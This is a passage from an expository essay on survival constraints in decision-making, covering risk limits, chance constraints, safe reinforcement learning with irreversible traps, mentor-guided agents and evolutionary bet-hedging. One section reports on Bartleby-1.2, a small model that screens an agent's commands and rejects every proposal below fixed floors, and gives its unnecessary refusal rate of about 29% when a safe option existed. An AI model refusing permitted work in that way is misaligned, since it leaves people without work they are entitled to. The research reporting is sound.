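A limit on risk and cost-benefit analysis can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose a new technology doubles the gain at every level of risk. An agency that uses cost-benefit analysis with L fixed at 15.8 million would then accept a risk of 4 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. An agency with a fixed limit would keep the old risk, and the price implied by its limit would double to about 31.6 million. People who say that no gain could persuade them to exceed the limit may therefore be describing their own rule correctly.

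Some choices made under a risk limit would not be made under any value of L. For example, an added option D, with a gain of 101 and a risk of 9 in a million, would be chosen under the limit of 1 in 100,000 because it has the largest gain among the options that qualify. But D beats A only if L is below 125,000, and beats B only if L is above about 538,000, so no value of L makes D the best option.

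The agency can do better than D by choosing at random between A and B. If it takes A with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11, the overall risk is exactly 1 in 100,000 and the expected gain is about 104.5. The shadow price is now a single number, about 505,000, which is the value of L that makes A and B equally good.

### Policies that depend on the starting point

Unlike the lexical decision process described earlier, a constrained one can require randomising, and its best policy can depend on the starting point. An agency might have to draw lots and build the dangerous option one time in eleven, which few would want to do. The two processes differ, according to Shakerinava and colleagues, because constraints violate independence as well as continuity.

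If the agency chooses directly between options A and B, it must take A, because B's risk of 1 in 10,000 is over the limit. Now suppose the agency will face this choice only if parliament approves the project, that the chance of approval is 1 in 20, and that there is no risk otherwise. A plan to choose B then has an overall risk of 1 in 200,000, which is within the limit, so the agency prefers B. Mixing both options with the same safe outcome has reversed the agency's preference, which violates independence.

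The right choice after approval therefore depends on when the agency started planning. If it applies the limit again after parliament approves, it will abandon its own plan. An agency that used lexical priority or a fixed L would have no reason to change its plan.

The same paper compares the rules on a route-planning problem, in which risk is the share of the route that lies inside an unsafe region. The lexical rule selects a longer route that avoids the region, while a penalty on risk selects a shorter one that passes through it. A constraint can produce either route, depending on the limit, and a limit of zero gives the same answer as the lexical rule. If every route crossed the region, however, a limit of zero would rule them all out, whereas the lexical rule would still select the least risky one.

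### Rewards for surviving

A cumulative budget suits resources such as fuel, where using less at one step leaves more for another. Milosevic and colleagues argue that it is less suited to other limits, such as the force on a robot's joint. They instead assign each action a probability of continuing, which falls when the action violates a limit. The learning algorithm multiplies the current reward and the weight of all later rewards by this probability. If a violation lowers the probability to one half, the current reward and all later rewards count half as much.

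This method corresponds to a constraint that the probability of surviving to a random stopping time must reach a chosen level. For a fixed multiplier η, the shadow price of survival, the Lagrangian adds η to the reward at every step while the agent survives.

Sometimes the agent needs no extra reward for surviving. If designers express an effort penalty f as a reward of 1 − f, the constant 1 already rewards survival. In a simulation of a humanoid with 90 muscles, one algorithm based on this idea produced a gait as realistic as an established method's. It reached its best result after 21 million training steps, while the established method took 90 million.

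This is useful evidence that a survival incentive can help an agent learn, but the guarantee is weak. The constraint averages survival over a random length of time, and "failure" is an event in the algorithm's model that may not match a physical breakdown. The method also does not limit total cost in general. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the expected total cost can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same.

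### When information has a negative value

Under a chance constraint, free information can hurt someone even if they could ignore it. In an example from R. A. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), learning the truth for certain was worse than receiving partial evidence, and both were worse than learning nothing.

The same pattern can occur with a levee. Suppose the chance of a high flood is 4%, and the law allows at most a 5% chance that the levee fails. A low levee costs 10 and fails only in a high flood, while a tall one costs 100 and never fails. Without a forecast, the town can legally build the low levee. With a perfect forecast, it must build the tall one whenever a high flood is coming, so its expected cost rises from 10 to 13.6. With a forecast that detects half of all high floods and never gives a false alarm, the expected cost is 11.8.

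| Forecast | Expected cost | Chance of failure | Value of the forecast in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% | – |
| Detects half of high floods | 11.8 | 2% | −1.8 |
| Perfect | 13.6 | 0 | −3.6 |

The forecasts look harmful because, under the rule, reducing the chance of failure below 5% has no value. If the town put a cost of 1,000 on a failure, the total expected cost would be 50 without a forecast and 13.6 with a perfect one, so the perfect forecast would be worth 36.4.

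The town could also apply the 5% limit once, to its plan as a whole, before hearing the forecast. It would then be free to ignore the forecast, so the forecast's value could not be negative. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for cautious decision-makers who work with a range of probabilities: free information can hurt them if they cannot choose a policy that ignores it. But a town that applied the limit this way might build a low levee while knowing that it would fail.

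In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper complained that Blau had only hinted at the wider contrast between Bayesian and classical statistics. R. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) used a utility function under which the anomaly disappears. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information”* (1987) that this changes the problem and so does not refute Blau. The levee example supports LaValle's point, since assigning failure a cost of 1,000 removes the anomaly only by replacing the limit with a price. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* used another numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

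Other critics objected to chance-constrained programming as a whole. Hogan, Morris and Thompson concluded in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) that it was seriously deficient as a way to model decisions. Charnes and Cooper's *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk"* (1983) argued that the critics' example was mistaken. Hogan, Morris and Thompson's *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) answered that this objection was a side issue.

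The anomaly matters for regulation because it can reward ignorance. In *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, Pozzi, Malings and Minca show that decision-makers may avoid information when regulations reflect priorities different from their own. For instance, a bridge owner might skip an inspection because a bad result would require expensive repairs.

Information can also be harmful without any such constraint. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) describes a mechanism that depends on failure being irreversible. Suppose depositors will withdraw their money if their confidence in a bank falls below 90%, and it is now at 92%. A report that is equally likely to move it to 96% or 88% leaves expected confidence unchanged. But the bad report would destroy the bank, while the good one would not make it any safer, because the depositors were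 staying anyway.

### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) uses a small Markov decision process to examine how often ordinary optimisation would choose a policy that a survival constraint forbids. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, a cautious policy earns a low reward r_l each year without risk. A risky policy earns a higher reward r_h, but each year it has a probability δ of causing a collapse to the degraded state, which yields no reward. Under either policy, a degraded environment recovers with probability ρ each year.

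The study judges the policies by three standards:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state.
- It is sustainable if its value is at least r_min, a chosen minimum, in every state that it eventually visits.
- It is safe if every state that it eventually visits is prosperous.

The cautious policy is worth r_l in the prosperous state. The risky policy is worth

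r_h (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

Barfuss and colleagues made rough estimates of how quickly three real systems might collapse and recover. The table applies their formulas to these estimates, with r_h = 1, r_l = 0.5, r_min = 0.3 and γ = 0.97, the midpoints of the ranges they considered. They put the climate's recovery rate close to zero, and the table sets it to exactly zero.

| System | Typical time to collapse | Typical time to recover | Value of risky policy when prosperous | Value of risky policy when degraded |
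|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, fast collapse | 20 years | Never | 0.38 | 0 |
| Climate, slow collapse | 50 years | Never | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fisheries | 20 years | 50 years | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | 0.77 | 0.07 |

For farmland and for a climate that collapses slowly, the risky policy is optimal because it is worth more in the prosperous state than the cautious policy, which is worth 0.5. In both cases, however, the risky policy is neither sustainable nor safe, because it eventually leads to a degraded state worth less than 0.3. For fisheries, the two policies are worth almost the same, and the study also found no clear answer.

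In general, the optimal policy fails both other standards when the risky policy is worth more than r_l in the prosperous state but less than r_min in the degraded one. A low probability of collapse, slow recovery and heavy discounting all make this more likely. In the slow climate case, the most extreme one, the risky policy is certain to lead eventually to the degraded state, from which there is no recovery. A discount rate of 3% a year is still enough to make that policy optimal.

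Barfuss and colleagues also varied all five of the model's parameters evenly between 0 and 1. The three standards agreed in about 45% of cases. Where they disagreed, the most common result was an optimal policy that was neither sustainable nor safe. These proportions don't measure how often the standards conflict in practice, because real systems are not spread evenly over the possible parameter values.

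The definition of safety is also so strict that the risky policy would be unsafe even if the annual chance of collapse were one in a trillion, because a collapse would still happen eventually. A planner who wanted to allow such a policy would instead need to cap the probability of collapse within a fixed period, such as a century.

### When no option meets the constraint

Barfuss and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the highest welfare among those that are both safe and sustainable. In their model, this works only if the cautious policy's income, r_l, is at least the minimum acceptable income, r_min. Otherwise neither policy qualifies, because the cautious one is safe but unsustainable and the risky one is unsafe.

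A limit of 1 in 10 million would also rule out options A, B and C, since even C's risk is nine times the limit. Expected utility and lexical priority can still rank the three, but a constraint alone cannot choose among them. One remedy is to relax the limit until an option qualifies. The first to qualify is C, which has the lowest risk, so the agency follows Roy's criterion in the cases where the danger is greatest.

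Another remedy is to let the decision-maker reject every option. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built this into Bartleby-1.2, a small language model that decides which commands a software agent may carry out. In one example, a server has run out of disk space and the only proposals are to wipe a live database or to crack the system's passwords, so a model that must pick from the list will do one or the other.

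Bartleby-1.2 scores each proposal on several goals and compares the scores with "survival floors", minimum levels that a proposal must meet whatever its other benefits. It adapts a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a decision-maker who cannot meet every target lowers one target at a time until some option is good enough. Selten's version doesn't limit how far the targets can fall, so it can end with a disastrous compromise. Bartleby-1.2 stops lowering targets at the floors and rejects all the proposals if none meets them.

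In a test where every proposal was unacceptable, Bartleby-1.2 refused in all 80 cases, while a model with no option to refuse never did. An ordinary model trained with an extra "refuse" option also refused every time, so the floors were not necessary for this result. The floors helped when the experimenters changed the minimum levels without retraining. Bartleby-1.2 then responded correctly in 24 of 48 pairs of cases, and the ordinary model in none. But when a safe proposal was available, Bartleby-1.2 refused unnecessarily about 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary model.

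Refusing every option is a solution only if doing nothing is acceptable. A server with a full disk may keep running for a while, and someone may think of a better command in that time. In Smith's example, doing nothing is unacceptable because the patient will die if the doctor refuses all three medicines.

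## Why does a learning algorithm have to assume survival?

The agency in the earlier examples knew the probability of catastrophe for each of its options. When nobody knows what an option will do, one way to find out is to try it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an unfamiliar environment, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to earn more. Researchers have proved exact results about how well this can work, but nearly all their guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

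### Regret and exploration

Regret is the shortfall of a learner's total reward compared with that of a reference policy. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, took the best possible policy as the reference. If that policy earns ρ* per step on average, and the learner has collected a total reward of R after T steps, then

regret = Tρ* − R

A learner that starts out ignorant will have some regret. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. If regret equals √T, for example, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step, and 1,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.001. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not shrink.

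A learner usually can't achieve sublinear regret unless it keeps trying actions that look bad. Suppose it can play either of two slot machines with unknown payouts. A few plays of each don't reliably show which is better, because the better machine may pay out less at first by chance. A learner that gives up on a machine too early may play the worse one forever and lose the same amount on average every time. So it has to keep going back to the machine that looks worse, though it can do so less and less often.

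Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, explores optimistically. It considers every environment that is statistically compatible with its observations so far, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for that environment. This leads it to try actions it has rarely taken, since they might still be excellent. If an action turns out badly, the new data rule out the optimistic guess and the algorithm switches to another policy. This works well unless the action is fatal, in which case the algorithm cannot use what it has learned.

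### How guarantees assume recovery

A slot machine is the same after each play, but in a Markov decision process an action can move the learner to a worse state, and the learner then needs time to get back. Jaksch and colleagues measure how long this can take with the diameter, D. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest such average over all pairs of states.

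With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret in an environment with S states and K actions is at most

34 · D · S · √(K · T · log(T/δ))

Suppose a factory's machines take ten times as long to repair as before, and the diameter, D, rises tenfold as a result. The number of steps needed to guarantee a given average regret then rises about a hundredfold, because it grows with the square of D. If a machine can break down permanently, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Any absorbing state has this effect, since no policy leads from it to any other state.

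No algorithm can remove the diameter from the bound altogether. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm, and for large enough T, there is an environment in which expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSKT). They conclude that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for any interesting bound on regret.

Another common approach is to divide time into episodes and return the learner to its starting point after each one. A chess program that loses starts another game, and a simulated car that crashes starts another drive. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with good guarantees in this setting eventually enter every trap they encounter, if the guarantees cover general enough environments. This does no harm in a simulator, but a simulator may leave out something that matters to a real spacecraft or patient. The learner then has to discover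 it in the real world, where there are no resets.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why a learner needs some assumption of this kind. An agent has two actions and has tried neither. Action 1 leads to a state with high reward forever, and action 2 to a state with low reward forever. If the high reward is 1, the low reward is 0 and the agent acts for T steps, the wrong choice loses it a reward of 1 on every step after the first, or T − 1 in total.

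The agent cannot tell which action is which, because swapping them would change nothing it observes before it chooses. Suppose it takes action 1 with probability q. Its expected regret is (1 − q)(T − 1) in the original environment and q(T − 1) in the swapped one. These add up to T − 1, so for any q at least one is (T − 1)/2 or more. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both environments, because the agent has no data when it chooses and the data it gets afterwards cannot help.

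Refusing to experiment does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent has a familiar action that pays 0.5 per step and only one untried action, which leads either to Heaven or to Hell. The agent earns 0.5 per step less than it could have if it never tries the action and it leads to Heaven, or if it tries the action at once and it leads to Hell. A rule that put survival first would choose the familiar action and accept the possible loss. But this works only because the agent knows that the familiar action is safe, and in the original problem it has no such action.

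A trap is a problem even for a learner that isn't seeking reward. *An optimal policy for learning controllable dynamics by exploration* (2025) studies agents whose only aim is to learn how their environment works. In its maze example, an agent that explores is likely to enter a trapping state and can then explore no further.

A planner can also overlook a trap if it predicts only the average of the possible next states. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that such a planner can make identical predictions in two environments even though only one contains an irreversible outcome. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to reach a goal and can take either a direct crossing of 20 steps or a detour of 24. In the first environment the crossing is always safe, so the detour wastes 4 steps. In the second, one crossing in ten ends in a state with no exit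 and uses up all 100 steps, so the crossing takes 28 steps on average, 4 more than the detour. The planner has to act the same way in both environments, so it loses 4 steps on average in one of them.

### Regret measured from the present state

Some definitions of regret remove the problem by comparing the learner with the best policy from its current state, instead of from where it began. An agent that has gone to Hell then has no regret, because every action there is equally bad. The same agent has a regret of 999 over 1,000 steps when compared from the start with a policy that went to Heaven.

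Jaksch and colleagues discuss an earlier definition of regret, from Strehl and Littman, that compares the two policies along the learner's own path. If future rewards have no weight, a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret under this definition, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards. Kosoy describes a version for episodes without resets that takes the learner's past episodes as given. Falling into a trap then adds to the learner's regret only in the episode where it happens.

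These definitions are useful after an irreversible mistake, when someone still has to decide what to do next and a comparison with what might have been doesn't help. But an algorithm can have low regret in this sense even if its actions led to ruin, so low regret is not evidence that the algorithm is safe.

### Curiosity and the cat

The standard of asymptotic optimality also starts from the present state. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches, with probability 1, the best achievable from its current position. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the first agent proved to meet this standard. The agent explores more often when it expects to learn more.

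A year later, the same three researchers, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, published *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). Its main theorem is that, for such an agent, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means roughly that the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they call being "incapacitated".

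The proof shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming up.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has observed, but in that environment one more try would bring the highest possible reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that try, so in that environment it falls short of the best achievable reward at every opportunity, and it is not asymptotically optimal.
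4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often.
5. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero.

With ε at 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

The third step requires the "No Heaven" assumption that no sequence of actions in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. An agent following such a sequence would have nothing to gain from experimenting further. The assumption is fairly mild, since it allows the highest reward to occur infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far try everything even where the assumption fails.

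Cohen and colleagues use a strong word, "incapacitated", for an agent that is unable to destroy itself. They defend it for advanced agents in the real world, where even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an agent without any such means must have lost much of its power to act. They accept that the word would be odd for a chess program. An agent in a closed, harmless environment could satisfy the theorem without having lost any of that power.

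The second step is the questionable one. Few people would jump off a roof a thousandth time because the first 999 jumps had not ruled out eternal bliss on the next. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent that can dismiss such possibilities from the start does not have to test them, but it loses the guarantee of doing well in every computable environment. The theorem is a good reason to abandon that guarantee as a goal for agents that can be destroyed, but it does not show that every learning agent is doomed.

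### Knowledge from outside

People learn about deadly risks without dying. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. They suggest this kind of learning, which their model does not cover, as a way to learn cautiously without a teacher. But a nonfatal illness is a warning about death only to someone who already believes that bad food can cause both. In Heaven or Hell, nothing that happens before the choice resembles either outcome.

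One remedy is to give the agent the knowledge in advance. Some researchers specify which actions are unsafe. Others give the agent a policy known to be safe and also reset the agent from time to time. Much of this work uses constrained decision processes, which can enforce a limit on danger but need information about what is dangerous.

Kosoy argues that the problem cannot be overcome without prior knowledge, but that this is not such a strong requirement, because somebody already has the knowledge for any task a person can do. That knowledge is hard to pass on because much of it is complex and partly intuitive. It may be easier to have a person available to help than to write everything down.

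Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring them might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate.

#### Asking an adviser

In Kosoy's model, the agent can hand over any decision to an adviser. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. From time to time it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If even one of them implies that the adviser would never take that action, the agent lets the adviser decide.

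This works because any action the adviser sometimes takes is safe. The adviser must also have at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state, but may otherwise perform badly, so the agent can do much better than its adviser. Kosoy proves that if the agent plans over a horizon 16 times as long, the bound on its total regret rises only eightfold and the bound on the number of decisions it hands over to the adviser only doubles.

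In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the learner ask for a different kind of help. The learner specifies a policy and receives a record of what would happen if someone followed it. In a large class of environments with traps, regret then grows like √T, while the amount of outside information grows only like log T. The bound also depends on how much damage an irreversible action can do. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), both regret and the number of requests can grow in proportion to T in the worst case.

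Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's average reward over 20 runs was higher than its mentor's and higher than those of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps.

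This is a small test with a mentor that never makes a fatal mistake. Cohen and colleagues also warn that Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts alone, it may still enter a trap because it has inferred something false from its observations.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell set the agent a different goal. Their word "catastrophe" covers any irreparable harm, so it is close to ruin in the sense used here. The payoff μ_t at step t is the probability of avoiding ruin at that step, given that the agent has survived so far. The agent tries to maximise the product

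μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its probability of surviving all T steps. Its regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal for this problem. With slot machines, an average shortfall of 1 in 100 per step over 10,000 steps would be a respectable result. If the shortfall is a 1 in 100 chance of ruin, the agent's probability of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. At a risk of 1 in a million per step, the total risk of ruin over 10,000 steps would be about 1%.

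#### When a mentor is not enough

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. The paper assumes local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant c,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ c × distance between x and x′

For example, an action the mentor recommends for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for an otherwise similar patient with a 3.1 mm spot.

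The first result is that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows if it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. The agent may then be almost certain not to survive, even when the mentor is certain to.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and c is 1. The agent can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

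#### A mentor whose policy the agent can learn

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, a class might contain the policies that recommend surgery whenever a tumour is above a certain size. Any single tumour could get either answer, but no policy in the class recommends surgery for the smaller of two tumours and not the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. By contrast, the policies in the negative result can give any combination of answers across 10,000 sections.

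The agent must know the class in advance, the class must have a finite VC dimension, and the situations must not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

Under these assumptions, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and it asks for help if it finds no similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one.

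#### Earning rewards as well as surviving

An agent that only has to survive may earn little reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to agents that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible transitions, infinitely many possible states and no resets. They measure regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

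Their proof splits this regret into two parts: the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent is in. An algorithm that reliably avoids ruin keeps both parts small, because over time it reaches nearly the same states as the mentor.

The main theorem states that both regret and the number of questions can be sublinear. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, each grows no faster than

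T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The assumptions are much the same as before: the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and local generalisation applies to the way actions change the state.

This growth is very close to linear when n is large. Over a million steps, and ignoring the other factors, the formula gives about 32,000 questions if n is 1, 530,000 if n is 10 and 930,000 if n is 100. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which means always recognising when something is unfamiliar, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

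The theorem nonetheless shows that an agent can learn in a dangerous environment like Heaven or Hell, without resets or prior knowledge of which actions are fatal, if it has a mentor who knows enough. The agent's safety still depends on the mentor's. If the mentor has a 10% chance of ruin, an agent with almost no regret has about a 10% chance too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent where no reliably safe mentor exists.

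### Why finite values are enough

None of these results gives survival an infinite value. Rewards in Heaven or Hell lie between 0 and 1, so an agent with T steps left can lose at most T in total reward. Making Hell infinitely bad would not help the agent, because it would still have no information about which action leads there.

Finite rewards can make an agent cautious if it can put probabilities on the outcomes. In the earlier choice, a familiar action pays 0.5 per step, and an untried one leads permanently to either Heaven, which pays 1 per step, or Hell, which pays 0. Leaving aside the first step, an agent that maximises expected reward should try the new action only if it has more than a 50% chance of leading to Heaven. If Hell paid −10 per step, the required chance would rise to about 95%.

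Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent stops exploring for good. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the date has a 50% chance of never coming. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already gives 1, so trying it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should keep to the first action from then on.

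An agent may stop exploring because, given its starting probabilities, another attempt is unlikely to be worthwhile. Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal, since it may miss a better reward forever. In an environment with traps, it would also need starting probabilities for which actions are fatal, and it could not safely learn them by trying the actions itself.

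## Do evolution and human institutions also learn only from survivors?

A single agent cannot safely find out which actions would kill it, but a population can. Suppose a thousand mice come across an unfamiliar, poisonous berry. Mice that eat it die, mice that avoid it breed, and any inherited dislike of the berry becomes more common. Natural selection adapts the population through these deaths without any individual mouse having to learn, but the population itself has to survive. Even Heaven or Hell, which no lone agent can solve, is easy for a group whose members try both actions and whose offspring inherit the better choice.

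The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats selection by death or bankruptcy as the outer of two levels of learning. This selection is slow and wasteful, but it measures what matters. Brains and business plans, the inner level, improve much faster but may improve toward the wrong goal. The outer level also supplies the inner one with knowledge. For example, the reflex to pull back from a flame spread because animals without it died more often.

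### Geometric mean growth

Populations grow by multiplication, so one generation with no survivors ends them. A hypothetical organism that has an equal chance of tripling its numbers or dying out each generation has a mean growth factor of 1.5. A second type grows steadily by a factor of 1.1. After ten generations, the first type's expected size is 58 times its starting size, compared with 2.6 times for the second. But the first type has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still existing. Its expected size is so large because its numbers have multiplied by 59,049 if it does survive.

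The geometric mean shows the difference. If a population grows by a factor of l₁ with probability p₁ and l₂ with probability p₂, its geometric mean growth is

G = l₁^p₁ × l₂^p₂

The geometric mean, G, is 0 for the first type and 1.1 for the second. Even when no year wipes out the whole population, G can be below 1 while the ordinary mean is above 1. A population that doubles in good years and shrinks to 40% in bad ones, with equal chance, has an ordinary mean of 1.2 but a geometric mean of about 0.89. Ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, leave it with 11% of its original numbers. Keiding (1974), in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, credits Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen with pointing this out to ecologists in 1969. In their model, a population is bound for extinction when the expected logarithm of its growth factor is below zero, or equivalently when G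 is below 1. Ergodicity economics applies the same average to wealth.

All this assumes that the members of a population win or lose together, which makes the gamble nearly certain to destroy the population. Suppose instead that each individual independently has either three offspring or none. The mean is still 1.5, and the line descending from any one founder has a 62% chance of eventually dying out. But if there are a hundred founders, the chance that all their lines die out is less than one in a billion billion.

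Selection can therefore favour different responses to risk at different levels. Gains and losses mostly add up within a lifetime but multiply across generations. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) uses this contrast to separate two kinds of adaptation to risk. In the later simulations of *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019), risk-prone behaviour evolved in fine-grained environments, where individuals' fortunes are less closely tied together.

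### Seeds that wait

Biologists use the term bet-hedging for a trait that lowers average reproductive success but makes it vary less from one generation to the next. The classic example is an annual plant whose seeds do not all germinate in the first year. Suppose a germinating seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, good and bad years are equally likely, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, the mean yearly growth factor is 2, the highest possible, but the first bad year kills the whole population. If none germinate, the population shrinks by 10% a year. The geometric mean of the growth factor is highest, at about 1.08, when 35% of the seeds germinate. The population then roughly doubles in good years and falls to about 58% of its size in bad ones.

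Spreading offspring across habitats has a similar effect. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, revisit a model with two habitats. In the first, the population grows by 20% in an average of two years out of three and falls by 30% in the other years. In the second, it falls by 2% every year, so a population that lived only there would disappear. Yet the geometric mean growth rate is highest when about 15% of the offspring go to the second habitat. The benefit is small, with growth of 0.35% a year compared with 0.27% for a population that stays entirely in the first.

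Real plants fit the theory unevenly. Ecologists at the Desert Laboratory in Arizona tracked desert annuals for 21 years and compared species that respond differently to rainfall. The laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* reports that species whose reproduction varied more from year to year had a smaller fraction of their seeds germinate, as expected if dormancy is a hedge. But the causation could run the other way. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* uses a model in which the size of the seed bank is fixed and other traits evolve. A large seed bank protects part of the population, which lets mutations spread that make growth after germination more erratic, and this would produce the same correlation.

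A more demanding test compares the germination fraction the theory predicts with the observed one. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022), in *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, did this for 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana*, a winter annual, using 15 years of population records and three years of field germination experiments. Delayed germination raised long-term fitness in only 7 of the 20. The predicted fractions were two to five times as high as the observed ones, so far more seed stayed dormant than the model predicted. Populations facing greater risks did not keep a larger share of their seed dormant.

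In *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode*, Fournet, Fouville and colleagues (2025) concluded from laboratory hatching tests that this parasitic worm hedges its bets, as some plants do. Its eggs can survive in the soil for more than ten years, but it cannot predict when a host will grow nearby. The *Clarkia* result is still a reason not to assume that any cautious-looking trait evolved to prevent extinction.

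### When survival calls for a gamble

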